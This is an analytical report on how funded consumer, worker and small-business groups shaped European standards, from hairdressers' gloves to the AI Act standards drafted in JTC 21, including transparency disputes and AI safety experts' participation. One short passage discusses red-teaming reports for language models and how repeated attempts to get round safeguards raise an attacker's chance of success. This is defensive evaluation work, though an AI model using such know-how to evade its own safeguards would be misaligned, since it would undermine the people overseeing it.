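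The work took about seven years. *A European/International standard*, a presentation by De Jongh (2025), one of ETUC's standardisation staff, dates its start to 2019 and the advanced draft to July 2021. Six laboratories then spent three months confirming that the proposed tests gave reliable results. CEN's *prEN ISO 374-6* (2023) records that the draft was published in April 2023. UNI Europa expected the final standard in the first half of 2024, but the final vote ran from May to July 2025 and the standard was published that November.

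Tests in the new standard follow what hairdressers do, as a comparison with the existing standard for chemical-resistant gloves shows:

| | General standard, EN ISO 374-1 | Hairdressers' standard, EN ISO 374-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Test chemicals | Chosen from a list of 18, according to the type of glove | All four of a hair dye ingredient, a bleach, a straightener and ethanol |
| Minimum time before a chemical passes through | More than 10 or 30 minutes, depending on type | More than 60 minutes |
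| Test temperature | 23°C | 33°C |
| Powder | No limit | At most 2 mg per glove |

These details come from *Protective gloves for hairdressers*, an article by SATRA, a testing organisation that sells glove tests but has no stake in ETUC's reputation. The general standard covers acids, alkalis, hydrocarbons and peroxides, so a glove could pass without being tested against hair dye. The higher test temperature is presumably closer to the temperature of a working hand. Manufacturers must tell hairdressers to wear a pair for no more than 60 minutes and preferably to change it within 30.

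According to the Slovak edition, Úrad pre normalizáciu, metrológiu a skúšobníctvo Slovenskej republiky's *STN EN ISO 374-6* (2026), CEN also prepared the standard to support the EU's Regulation on protective equipment, under a Commission request. Once the Commission cites the standard, gloves that meet it will be presumed to conform to the Regulation. UNI Europa overstated this when it wrote that all hairdressers' gloves would then have to comply with the standard, which remains a voluntary way of meeting the law.

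ETUC can fairly claim that it helped create a new standard, but its influence on the requirements is less clear. It hasn't published its original proposals for the 60-minute limit or the choice of chemicals, so outsiders can't tell whether it wanted more. Hairdressing employers also supported the project from the start, so ETUC met a neglected need through money and persistence rather than winning a victory over industry.

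### Other products

ANEC claims credit for several other changes:

| Product | ANEC's request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Window blinds | In 2010, better protection against cords that can strangle children | The Commission set safety requirements in 2011, and three standards followed in 2014 |
| Music players | From 2007, safe sound limits, which the standards lacked | Standards amended in 2011; the default limit is 85 decibels, which users can raise to 100 after a warning |
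| Children's clothing | A standard on cords and drawstrings | A ban on cords around the head and neck for children under seven |
| Pushchairs for jogging | Reflectors, with the consumer council of the German standards body | CEN included visibility requirements in the standard it adopted in 2024 |

ANEC's claim to have influenced the standards on blinds is strong, because it reports that its representatives were the only child safety experts contributing to them. Its influence on music players is less clear, because an EU scientific committee had also warned that up to 10 million people risked permanent hearing loss, and the Commission might well have acted on that warning alone. The result was also a compromise, since listeners can still choose a level well above the default.

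The environmental organisation ECOS sided with part of industry on refrigerants. Propane warms the climate far less than many of the synthetic gases used in refrigeration, but it is flammable, and the international safety standard for commercial refrigerators capped it at 150 grams per circuit. ECOS joined manufacturers of propane equipment in LIFE FRONT, an EU-funded project to remove such barriers. In 2019 the IEC raised the cap to about 500 grams. ECOS probably deserves only modest credit, because the manufacturers stood to gain sales and had their own experts, and the IEC had begun work on the limit before the project started.

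Small firms have different priorities. Small Business Standards' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that its written input directly led to changes in the requirements and tests for a type of emergency breathing apparatus, to reflect "realistic needs" and the constraints of small firms. The report doesn't describe the old and new requirements. SBS also says it secured a change to a draft Commission request on windows and doors to allow calculation alongside physical tests, which saves small manufacturers money. A cheaper test may be just as good as an expensive one, but such changes don't necessarily protect the public better, so any count of an organisation's successes needs to consider whether each change strengthened or weakened protection.

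Another of SBS's claims is hard to reconcile with CEN's records. SBS recommended rejecting a draft Commission request on structural metal products because its deadlines were unrealistic, and reports that the Commission will reissue the request with new ones. CEN lists a request on the same products among those it accepted in 2025. This may be the reissued version, but neither organisation gives the old and new deadlines needed to check.

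### Requests that failed

ANEC asked CEN for a standard on nappy sacks, the thin plastic bags that parents use for dirty nappies and that can suffocate a baby. CEN didn't take up the request because data on deaths was available from only one country, according to *The use of injury data as driver for effective product safety standards*, a conference abstract by Vandenberghe, a member of ANEC's staff. ANEC also failed to get child safety into the standard for small off-road motorbikes, or the risk from hoods into the one for children's clothing, though it had won the argument about cords on clothing.

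Vandenberghe says some participants use the lack of data as an excuse to avoid improving standards. Only a few EU countries systematically collect injury data, so a lack of reported deaths elsewhere is weak evidence that none occurred. But a committee has some reason to ask for more than one country's figures before it writes a rule for 34 countries. The abstract doesn't include the committees' side of the argument. A European injury database would help settle such disputes but would cost a consumer organisation far more than an expert's seat. ANEC was still calling for such a database in early 2026.

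### What successful cases had in common

Most of the successes had legal backing from the Commission, which issued requests on appliances, music players and protective equipment, and set requirements for blinds in a formal decision. Without such backing, a committee can decline a project, as CEN did with nappy sacks. ANEC's evidence was most useful when it reached the Commission before the committee had a task, because the resulting request obliged engineers to work on a problem they had previously excluded.

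Timing matters in other settings too. Mattli and Büthe's *Setting International Standards* (2003) used survey data on American and European firms to study who gains from international standardisation. The study found that Europeans had an advantage because their national systems, which passed on information early and produced a single position, suited ISO and IEC better than the fragmented American system did. The study is about firms, but a consumer federation that learns of a project late, or whose members disagree, faces a similar handicap.

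Evidence works best in a form the committee can use. The glove project tested its own proposed methods in six laboratories, which answered the obvious technical objection before the vote. ANEC acknowledges that its later tests of toasters and grills didn't use the measuring probe the standard prescribes. Those tests can show that a surface is dangerously hot, but opponents can argue that the results aren't comparable with the standard's limit.

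Successful work also needed people who stayed for years. The appliance revisions took eight years from ANEC's survey to the last main amendment, and follow-up work continued until 2015. *Social Capital for Hire?* (Dokko and Rosenkopf, 2010) studied job changes among people working on American wireless standards and found that firms gained influence in committees when they hired people with good connections there. A funded organisation would therefore lose some of its influence if its expert left, so a six-month lapse in its grant may set it back by more than six months. Two years after SBS published its position on the compatibility of building data formats, an SBS expert went on to chair the ISO committee drafting a policy on the subject.

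Allies matter because funded organisations have no vote in CEN or CENELEC. The German consumer council supported ANEC's request on pushchairs. While the final ballot on gloves was open, De Jongh told an audience from the hairdressing sector that the sector's support for a positive vote was essential. In *Competing Through Cooperation*, Leiponen (2008) found that companies contributed more to the specifications of 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile phone standards, if they also worked with their peers in outside industry groups. Consumer and union federations give their national members a similar way to work together, though with much less money.

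*NGO Power in Global Social and Environmental Standard-Setting* (Boström and Hallström, 2010) comes closest to studying this kind of participant. It compares non-profits' involvement in ISO 26000, ISO's guidance on social responsibility, with that in two schemes that certify timber and fish. The non-profits drew power from moral authority, expertise, networks and the ability to monitor companies, but struggled to sustain it because they had little money. Volpato and Eliantonio reached a similarly mixed conclusion about the four EU-funded organisations at ETSI. These studies rely mainly on cases and interviews, so they are better at explaining how influence works than at measuring its size.

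International committees are harder for all of these reasons. ECOS cites ISO data showing that consumer representatives make up less than 1% of the participants recorded in ISO's technical bodies. About 40% of the European standards cited in support of EU law are identical or nearly identical to ISO or IEC texts, so weak consumer representation in international committees also affects European standards. ANEC now pursues its remaining demands on appliances at the IEC, where it takes part through Consumers International, a worldwide federation.

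Some subjects may not belong in a standard. In its presentation to CEN and CENELEC, ETUC listed three that ISO had taken up anyway: the allocation of staff, performance management, and forced labour and human trafficking. It pointed out that unions and employers settle workplace matters by negotiation, sometimes with governments as a third party. A glove has a measurable property that six laboratories can test, and unions and employers both wanted it to work, but how hard a manager may push an employee is a question of power and rights, on which a consensus among technical experts has little authority. A union that joins such a project may improve the text but also lend it legitimacy, while one that stays away leaves the drafting to others.

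## What funded organisations have changed in the AI Act standards

ANEC and ETUC both take part in JTC 21, where much of the work concerns people's rights as well as engineering. Their influence there is harder to judge than in the standards for toasters or gloves. By July 2026 the committee had finished only one of the main standards the Commission requested, and outsiders can't see who proposed what in the others. The committee wrote the finished standard because the international alternative dealt with the wrong kind of risk. Consumer and worker groups shared that objection, but so did the Commission, so the decision doesn't show how much influence the groups had.

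### Where the standards stand

JTC 21's schedule slipped repeatedly. The table compares its June 2025 plans with its position in December 2025, both from the newsletter that ETUC runs for the committee, and with a July 2026 list from Portail Qualité.

| Subject | Plan in June 2025 | Position in December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management (18286) | Committee draft in internal ballot | Public enquiry until 22 January 2026 | Published |
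| Risk management (18228) | Committee draft in internal ballot | Draft due in mid-December | Draft |
| Data (18284) | Internal ballot in August | Working draft due around the new year | Draft |
| Bias (18283) | Internal ballot in August | Working draft due around the new year | Draft |
| Human oversight (18229-3) | Part of a wider draft on trustworthiness | Enquiry due to open on 23 January 2026 | Draft |
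| Conformity assessment (18285) | Internal ballot by September | Enquiry due by February 2026 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity (18282) | Public enquiry in July | Under revision after a Commission review | Draft |

A "draft" in the last column may be an early text or one that has been through public enquiry. Human oversight, logging and transparency used to share a draft, but each now has its own.

As of April 2025, the drafts were due to enter public enquiry one after another over the summer, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). By December only the quality management draft had done so. An organisation that had paid an expert to cover those summer enquiries would have paid for the wrong months. The Commission's checks caused some of the later delay. When the Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft in late 2025, it found so many shortcomings that the drafting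 team began a comprehensive rewrite, ETUC reported.

The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to finish the standards by the end of 2026. Even if they met that target, companies would have about eleven months to apply the standards before the first date, minus the time the Commission needs to assess and cite them.

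Until 2026, the committee had published very little of its own. Of the 11 documents it had published by June 2025, eight came from ISO and IEC, where the Annex III organisations have few rights. The other three were technical reports, which give information but set no requirements.

### Whose risk counts

The main dispute over the content of the standards was about the meaning of "risk". ISO's general vocabulary defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", normally the objectives of the organisation applying the standard. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and requires providers to look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Consumer and worker representatives wanted the standards to follow the Act.

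The two definitions can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications, and a flaw in it wrongly rejects 1,000 older applicants a year. The company puts the chance of a lawsuit at 5% and its cost at 400,000 euros, so it expects to lose 20,000 euros. Repairing the flaw would cost 60,000 euros. If the company counts only the risk to itself, it will leave the flaw unrepaired. If it counts the harm to applicants, it would struggle to call the remaining risk acceptable, because the repair would cost 60 euros for each person spared in the first year.

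ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society. But organisations weigh the results against criteria they have largely set themselves, whereas the Act requires providers to reduce the harm to people.

The European Commission had publicly rejected ISO/IEC 42001 on this ground by January 2025. In June 2025, JTC 21 held an internal ballot on drafts of its own quality management standard, EN 18286, and its risk management standard. According to CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*, ETUC's AI task force met on 13 June to agree joint comments and sent them to the working group, which received many others. ETUC reported that the group unanimously agreed on the quality management draft on 14 October.

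The group's unanimity after more than a year of argument suggests that its ANEC and ETUC experts had no objection serious enough to maintain, but it doesn't show what they had won. The Commission's objection probably decided the main question. Only the Commission can cite a standard, so even the firms that preferred the international text had a reason to give way. The funded organisations may have helped keep the subject open until the Commission's position was clear, but the result could well have been the same without them.

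JTC 21 adopted ISO's guidance on AI risk management in 2024. In May 2025 it agreed to hold a ballot on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard, and the public enquiry ran from 20 November 2025 to 12 February 2026. Neither text is meant to give a presumption of conformity with the Act, but a company could still advertise a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. Customers who don't know the difference may take it as proof that the company has dealt with the risks to them.

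#### The risk management standard

The standard on risk management matters more than the one on quality management, because it will set out how providers should find, judge and reduce the risks of a particular system. By November 2025 the working group had dealt with the objections to the definitions and general requirements, and was still working through those on the risk management process. The group had therefore largely settled the meaning of risk well before the public could comment.

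The main evidence of a change to the standards' content is StandICT fellow Anita Prinzie's account of a draft clause that requires consulting affected people or their proxies. The Act's article on risk management doesn't require this, so the clause would do more than restate the law. If it survives into the published text, it will be the best sign so far that people arguing for the public changed the substance of an AI standard. ANEC, ETUC, equality bodies and several academics all had reason to want the clause, so no one organisation could claim credit for it.

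It is harder to tell whether ANEC's other requests influenced the standards. At a webinar in April 2025, speakers from ANEC and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency called for continuous risk assessment and for standards flexible enough to keep up with AI. In December, ANEC held another webinar on how AI affects vulnerable consumers. The Act already requires providers to manage risk throughout a system's life and to consider its effect on children and other vulnerable groups, so if the standard covers these points, the committee may have been following the law rather than ANEC.

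One decision may have gone against the public interest. The working group set aside a catalogue of risks, to which experts had contributed material, so that it could finish the main standard sooner. It planned to return to the catalogue in 2026. The July 2026 list includes a checklist for AI risk management, apparently the same project, as a technical report. If so, a provider who follows the main standard would have a procedure for finding risks but no obligation to use the checklist. An experienced company might not need a checklist, but a small provider may never have thought about how scheduling software affects workers' sleep, and a compulsory list could help it more than a well-drafted procedure.

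### Bias, data, human oversight and conformity assessment

There is hardly any evidence of what the funded organisations have achieved in the remaining standards, but the published descriptions show where they might seek changes. In December 2025, the draft on bias covered, among other things, bias that the provider and the deployer (the organisation using the system) do not want, judged by their own specifications. This resembles the organisational idea of risk. A company that specified a preference for recent graduates might not regard the resulting disadvantage to older applicants as unwanted, but EU equality law can treat that preference as indirect discrimination whatever the company intended.

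The description says only that the standard includes this kind of bias, so the draft may cover others. The committee also has a reason to be cautious, because the European Commission's checklist for assessing harmonised standards says they should avoid interpreting legal requirements. A consumer group that asked for a definition of unlawful discrimination would therefore probably fail. It would have a better chance with a narrower request, such as a rule that providers must test for differences between groups even if their specifications don't address them.

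The same checklist limits what trade unions can obtain on human oversight. A union might want the standard to guarantee that the person overseeing an AI system at work, usually an employee, has enough time and authority to overrule it. But under the checklist, requirements should concern the product's design and properties rather than a company's competence or resources. ETUC could still ask for features that make oversight practical, such as a clear explanation of an output or an easy way to stop the system. It would have to pursue staffing through labour law or collective bargaining.

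A shortage of contributors seems to be holding back the data standard. The draft will define how to measure whether a dataset is representative, relevant, complete and correct, and in December 2025 ETUC noted that the project needed more contributions. An expert who could write a good test for representativeness would probably have met little resistance then. In late 2025, the committee also had to restart its editorial team for the conformity assessment standard, which covers how a provider shows that its system complies. Consumer groups have a strong interest in this standard because most providers will assess themselves, but nothing published so far shows whether these groups have influenced it.

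JTC 21 is also writing a technical report on assessing the impact of AI on fundamental rights, the subject closest to the purpose of groups such as Equinet, the network of national equality bodies. A technical report is one of the weakest types of document because it can't set requirements. The subject is covered only in a report because the Commission's request concerns the duties of providers, while the Act makes some users of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies, carry out these assessments.

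### The inclusiveness task group

SBS and ETUC initiated a task group on inclusiveness, which JTC 21 created in January 2023. ETUC has chaired it from the start, and Cezara Popovici of ANEC became co-chair in 2025. The group meets monthly, and its regular participants include SBS, some civil society groups, a few industry representatives and the Commission.

Its best-known product is the newsletter, which reached its twelfth edition in December 2025. It has about 500 subscribers, according to CEN and CENELEC, and anyone can read it online. It explains which drafts are open for comment, when each enquiry closes and what each document covers, which saves small organisations from searching 34 national websites. Confidentiality keeps most of the disagreements out of it, so a reader learns that the risk management group had more than 400 objections to review but not what they concerned. Lack of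 money also kept all of its contributors from attending SC 42's plenary in Sydney in October 2025, so they worked from the meeting documents.

The task group has also found a way to consult outsiders without circulating a draft. On 22 April 2025, the group and the British AI Standards Hub held an online workshop for invited civil society organisations from several countries. The editors of the risk management standard presented its structure and heard the participants' views. This was well timed, because the committee held its internal ballot on the draft in June. There is no public record of what the participants asked for or whether the editors used any of it.

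In its March 2025 survey, the group asked experts which interests they represented, how much experience of standardisation they had, how much time they could spend on it, and how well they knew the AI Act and fundamental rights. The answers could show, for example, whether civil society experts have less time than company experts or whether engineers need legal training. In November, the task group presented proposals to the committee based on the results. The results and proposals are on the standards bodies' internal platform, so outsiders can't check whether JTC 21 has carried out the proposals.

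Plenary attendance has grown. More than 160 people took part in Stavanger in May 2025, and around 200 registered for Copenhagen that November. The civil society participants in Copenhagen included 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, Equinet, and ForHumanity, which writes criteria for auditing AI. SaferAI, a French non-profit concerned with AI risk, had people in national delegations. ETUC's two reports don't give the number of civil society participants, so their share may have risen or fallen. Attendance also grew as the AI Act's deadlines approached, which gave companies and consultants a reason to attend.

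Some organisations have taken on more work than their number of experts would suggest. An SBS expert convenes the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in all five working groups, according to the European Commission, whereas ECOS mostly monitors the work on AI. These differences don't match the size of the grants. The Commission's annual support for all standards work has averaged 1.65 million euros for SBS, 1.37 million for ANEC, 833,000 for ECOS and 366,000 for ETUC, which nevertheless leads the task group and runs the newsletter.

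The SBS convenor influences which problem the group discusses first and when a discussion ends, but has to run meetings impartially and so cannot dictate the content of the standards. SBS represents small firms, many of which will have to comply with the Act, so its success in obtaining the post is weak evidence of how much influence consumers or workers have.

### The faster procedure

By autumn 2025 the requested standards were months behind even the revised timetable. On 30 September the Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC responded by stopping JTC 21 from registering new projects that were not directly linked to the Commission's request. Each working group also has to finish resolving the enquiry comments on its requested standards before it can start on anything new.

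The second step, which CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced in October, had two parts:

- JTC 21 would set up a small drafting group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments".
- If the national bodies voted in favour of a draft at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote. JTC 21 would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

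The announcement does not name the six drafts or the experts. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted the Annex III organisations. Some experts in the working groups objected. According to ETUC, the committee's chair then drew up an implementation plan that took their concerns into account. ETUC gives no details of the concerns or the plan.

The case for the measures rested on the Act's timetable. In October 2025 the first high-risk duties were still due to apply in August 2026, when companies would have had no harmonised standards to follow. Small firms would have suffered most, because they can't easily afford lawyers to interpret the Act. A few experts who know a text well can also correct it faster than a large group. The freeze on new projects may have helped ANEC and ETUC, which have too few people to follow every proposal.

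Drafting in intensive groups left less room for participants with few experts. A large company can spare someone at short notice, whereas a consumer organisation might have one person covering several standards. Choosing only active experts also shut out newcomers. StandICT's call of early 2026 therefore used public money to bring new people to the committee just after CEN and CENELEC had reserved the most important drafting for experts already active there. A working group will also find it harder to reopen basic choices in a nearly finished draft it receives for final comments than in one it wrote itself.

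Postponing the comments could do more damage. Suppose ANEC pointed out during an enquiry that a draft let providers skip testing on people with disabilities, and the committee agreed. If the vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC could still publish the flawed text and correct it in the next version. Meanwhile, companies would design their products to meet the flawed version. To prevent this, ANEC would have to persuade enough national bodies to vote against the whole draft. The procedure therefore gives comments less weight and votes more, which reduces ANEC's influence because it can comment but not vote.

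The committee may not have used this power in full. The timetable presented in Copenhagen a month later still included strictly time-limited meetings to resolve comments and a final validation stage. The quality management standard appeared within about six months of its enquiry, which would fit either route. Comparing the enquiry draft with EN 18286:2026 would show whether the committee made substantial changes.

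The case for rushing the standards weakened in July 2026, when the law postponing the high-risk duties took effect and moved the first deadline back by sixteen months. Companies still need time to apply the standards, so a short drafting phase remains reasonable, but publishing a text with known faults is harder to justify. CEN and CENELEC could keep the small drafting group and still require the committee to resolve every substantial enquiry comment before publication.

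If the standards fail altogether, the AI Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications instead. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. If it did adopt common specifications, consumer groups would lose their committee seats, but they would deal with a public authority that is accountable for the result.

### The transparency dispute

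In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that counted JTC 21's members, asked the Commission for the affiliations of the committee's experts and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on quality and risk management. It also sent a legal paper arguing that the rule of law requires openness in standardisation. On 16 July it complained to the European Ombudsman, saying it wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, publish minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

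The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that the public interest in knowing the law can require the Commission to give access to them. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the same principle should apply to how the standards are made.

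The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory in August 2025 that it didn't hold documents showing experts' affiliations and didn't receive the minutes directly. A few Commission officials can open JTC 21's folders on the standards bodies' platform, where the minutes are, so the refusal depended on treating access to a document as different from holding it. The group did not ask the Commission to reconsider, so it never got the final refusal it needed to test this distinction in court.

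The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September and asked to inspect the European Commission's documents (Anjinho, 2025). The Commission replied in February 2026 that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. It argued that the judgments therefore don't apply to drafts and minutes, and that disclosing these would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. A year earlier, it had given personal data protection and copyright as the reasons for secrecy.

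The Commission is right that a draft has no legal effect, but by the time a standard becomes law, the negotiations that produced it are over and nobody can use the information to influence them. The commercial argument for secrecy is stronger for the text of a draft, which the standards bodies hope to sell, than for a list of members, which has no obvious sales value. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission could legally require more openness from the standards bodies.

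The European Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. She based this finding on the Commission's review of the standards and the concrete steps it had taken to keep the standards bodies accountable. She also accepted that the Commission was working to increase civil society's participation. But she stressed that transparency matters in any procedure that produces measures with a key role in applying EU law, and suggested ways to encourage the standards bodies to be more open. Two days later she announced the outcome as a request to the Commission for greater transparency.

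Corporate Europe Observatory lost its complaint against the Commission, but the Ombudsman supported part of its argument. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to follow her suggestions, and the Commission cannot simply order CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations, to change their rules. Legislators can require such changes, and the Commission's October 2026 proposal would oblige standards bodies to publish who takes part.

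#### Why secrecy hides influence

To show that a funded organisation changed a clause, a researcher needs to know what the clause said before, who asked for the change and who resisted it. Suppose four experts, from ETUC, a university, a ministry and a consultancy, supported adding a rule to the bias draft on testing for differences between groups. The public record would show only the new wording. If the consultant's client sells bias-testing software, the change is partly a commercial success. If a large provider fought the rule for months, ETUC achieved much more than if everyone had agreed at once.

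The committee's code of conduct bars ETUC from publishing whose opposition it overcame, so its funders have to trust what it tells them about the effort involved. A company's influence can stay hidden in the same way, even if it got what it wanted in every meeting.

The funded organisations could do something about this without new rules. The copyright policy that the European Commission cites lets contributors keep using their own contributions as long as this doesn't harm the exploitation of the common work. Once a standard appears, ANEC and ETUC could probably publish the wording they had proposed, without the surrounding draft, so that readers could compare it with the final text. Rejected proposals would be as valuable as accepted ones, because a list of successes alone would again hide how much the committee refused.

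### Changed, partly changed, unchanged or unknown

The grades below compare what had happened by late 2026 with what consumer, worker and rights groups wanted. The last column gives an estimate of the groups' own contribution.

| Subject | Grade | Evidence | Contribution of these groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quality management standard that deals with risk to people | Changed | JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead of relying on ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act | Probably secondary, since the Commission rejected the international text |
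| Risk management | Partly changed | One expert's account of a duty to consult affected people, but the risk catalogue has left the main standard | Plausible and possibly important, though shared |
| Bias | Unknown | In December 2025 the description still referred to bias that providers and deployers do not want | No public evidence |
| Data, human oversight and conformity assessment | Unknown | The texts were still drafts in July 2026 | No public evidence |
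| The committee's working methods | Partly changed | A task group, a newsletter, a workshop and more participants, followed by a procedure that narrowed drafting | Large for the task group, small for the faster procedure |
| Publication of members and minutes | Unchanged | The Ombudsman made suggestions, and the proposed law is still under negotiation | Mainly Corporate Europe Observatory, which is outside the committee |

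The most secure result is weak evidence for the value of the grants, because the funded organisations and the Commission agreed on the subject. The risk management standard will be a better test. Providers have no commercial reason to want a duty to consult the people their products affect, and the Act doesn't impose one, so someone in the working group would have to keep pushing for a binding clause to get it into the published standard.

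## What participation by AI safety experts would need

A few AI safety organisations already help write standards. The two with the clearest record in Europe are SaferAI, a French non-profit, and the AI Standards Lab, a small research group. Neither can get an EU operating grant because AI safety fits none of the four categories in Annex III, so both depend on philanthropic donors.

### Who does the work now

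SaferAI, founded in 2023, studies how to measure and reduce the risks of advanced AI. Its head of standards, James Gealy, is co-project leader of JTC 21's risk management standard, according to AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. He also edits ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, an SC 42 document on benchmarking and red-teaming large language models. By May 2026 he was leading a preliminary work item in SC 42 on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). Committees use these items to explore a subject before voting on whether to start a project.

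These are influential positions for someone from a small non-profit with no special status in EU law. An editor chooses the initial wording, which others have to argue to change, although the final text has to reflect what the group agrees. Because the drafts are confidential, outsiders can't tell which clauses of the risk management standard came from SaferAI.

Gealy spent fifteen years testing and operating spacecraft at Northrop Grumman and Airbus before he worked on AI. A committee needs people who can write procedures that engineers will follow, and a machine-learning researcher may never have done that. Funders looking for safety experts could therefore also recruit from aviation, medical devices or nuclear power.

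The AI Standards Lab began in March 2023 as a project at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to try AI safety research. Led by Koen Holtman, it turns research papers into text a standards committee can use. Its analysts review the literature and write checklists of risk sources, harms and countermeasures, following an internal style guide. In a recruitment notice for early 2024, the lab offered two or three analysts eight to twelve months of work writing contributions for JTC 21, at $25 to $35 an hour.

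The Lab's main publication, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), is a catalogue for general-purpose AI. It avoids text under other people's copyright, so a committee can reuse it more easily. JTC 21's risk management group set aside a similar catalogue, and JTC 21 doesn't publish who contributed to it. If the Lab contributed, most of its work has so far been left out of the text that providers will have to follow to gain the presumption of conformity.

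Researchers can also help without joining a committee. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and an ISO guidance document, ISO/IEC 23894, for developers of general-purpose models. The AI Standards Lab planned to convert parts of an earlier version into contributions to JTC 21. This division of labour is sensible because most researchers would rather write one good document than attend meetings for three years, but someone still has to attend the meetings and defend the text.

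In the United States, SaferAI joined the first phase of the NIST consortium, and the Federation of American Scientists announced that it had joined too (FAS, 2024). NIST has not published what either contributed.

### Who pays them

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $311,000 for SaferAI and a combined $328,000 for the AI Standards Lab and Holtman's research company. About a third of each sum was a matching pledge, which the recipient could claim only by raising money from other donors. Together, the two grants were less than 2% of the $34.3 million that the fund recommended that year. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $200,000 for the AI Standards Lab.

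SaferAI has also received money through Manifund, a platform on which selected people give away a donor's money. One of them, Adam Gleave, gave SaferAI most of his remaining budget of about $125,000 for general support and for hiring two machine-learning researchers. SaferAI also rates AI companies' risk management and advises policymakers, so only part of its income pays for standards work.

SaferAI says its funders are institutions and individuals from the wider AI safety field, but that it can't publish a detailed list. This may be reasonable, since some donors want privacy, but it means outsiders have to rely on SaferAI's word about whether a company with an interest in the standard pays for its time. An organisation that co-leads a standard with legal effect should tell the public who pays for that work, even if it keeps other donors private.

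### The texts where safety expertise matters most

The risk management standard, prEN 18228, will describe how providers of high-risk systems should identify hazards, estimate risks, control them and monitor the controls. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*, providers must set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable. The standard's quality therefore depends partly on whether providers must show that their tests support their criteria.

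Suppose a company sells software that ranks emergency calls and decides that the software may misjudge at most one urgent call in 1,000. It tests the software on 500 urgent calls and finds no mistakes. Software that misjudged six urgent calls in 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of passing this test. To rule out an error rate above one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the company would need about 3,000 urgent calls without a mistake. An expert in testing could propose a clause requiring samples large enough to support the company's criterion, and few people would have a principled reason to object.

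ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 could require evaluators to report how many attempts they allowed, what tools the model had and how hard they tried to get around its safeguards. The number of attempts matters because if a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of attempts, an attacker who can try 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. A report that gives only the 5% figure will make the model look much safer than it is. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo know from experience which of these details change the result.

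Experts could apply the same skills to other documents. In December 2025, SC 42 was voting on one about statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, and JTC 21 planned to open the enquiry on its own draft on accuracy and robustness in February 2026, according to ETUC.

Most AI safety specialists study general-purpose models, for which the EU has no harmonised standards. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to test its code of practice before starting work on standards, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. This delay gives safety researchers time to prepare a text for the first meeting. The AI Standards Lab's catalogue and the Berkeley profile by Barrett and colleagues could serve as a starting point, but so could a company's internal policy.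 The work Gealy leads in SC 42 may be the researchers' earliest chance to contribute, since JTC 21 often starts from international texts.

### Proposals for widening participation

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, made the best-known proposals before legislators had finished the AI Act. For the institute's *Inclusive AI governance*, Galvagna (2023) interviewed members of JTC 21 and civil society groups, and recommended more categories in Annex III, more StandICT grants for civil society and a central support hub. Galvagna acknowledged interviewing few people, partly because the committee's membership is secret.

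#### More categories in Annex III

Galvagna suggested adding categories for the rights and policy areas that the AI Act affects, such as privacy, elections and education. The Commission's October 2026 proposal appears to keep the current four categories, but Parliament and the Council can still amend it.

A category for AI safety alone would be hard to justify in a law that also covers toys and lifts, and few AI safety organisations have members in enough countries to qualify. A broader category for public safety and fundamental rights would be more realistic. AI safety groups could join a federation with rights organisations, though the two sometimes disagree about which risks deserve attention.

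Legal eligibility would not be enough for AI safety experts to participate. ANEC once asked a coalition of fifteen civil society groups specialising in AI policy how to reword unclear requirements in the draft Act, and none replied. When Galvagna surveyed groups outside JTC 21, none was certain it could spare the time. If legislators add categories of eligible organisation without adding money, more organisations will share the same small budget.

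#### More StandICT grants for civil society

StandICT's call on JTC 21 in early 2026 moved in this direction, though associations received almost none of the awards. The programme could reserve part of its budget for people who aren't paid by companies with a stake in the standards, and offer two-year grants. Neither change would need legislation, so this is the easiest of the three proposals to carry out.

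#### A central hub

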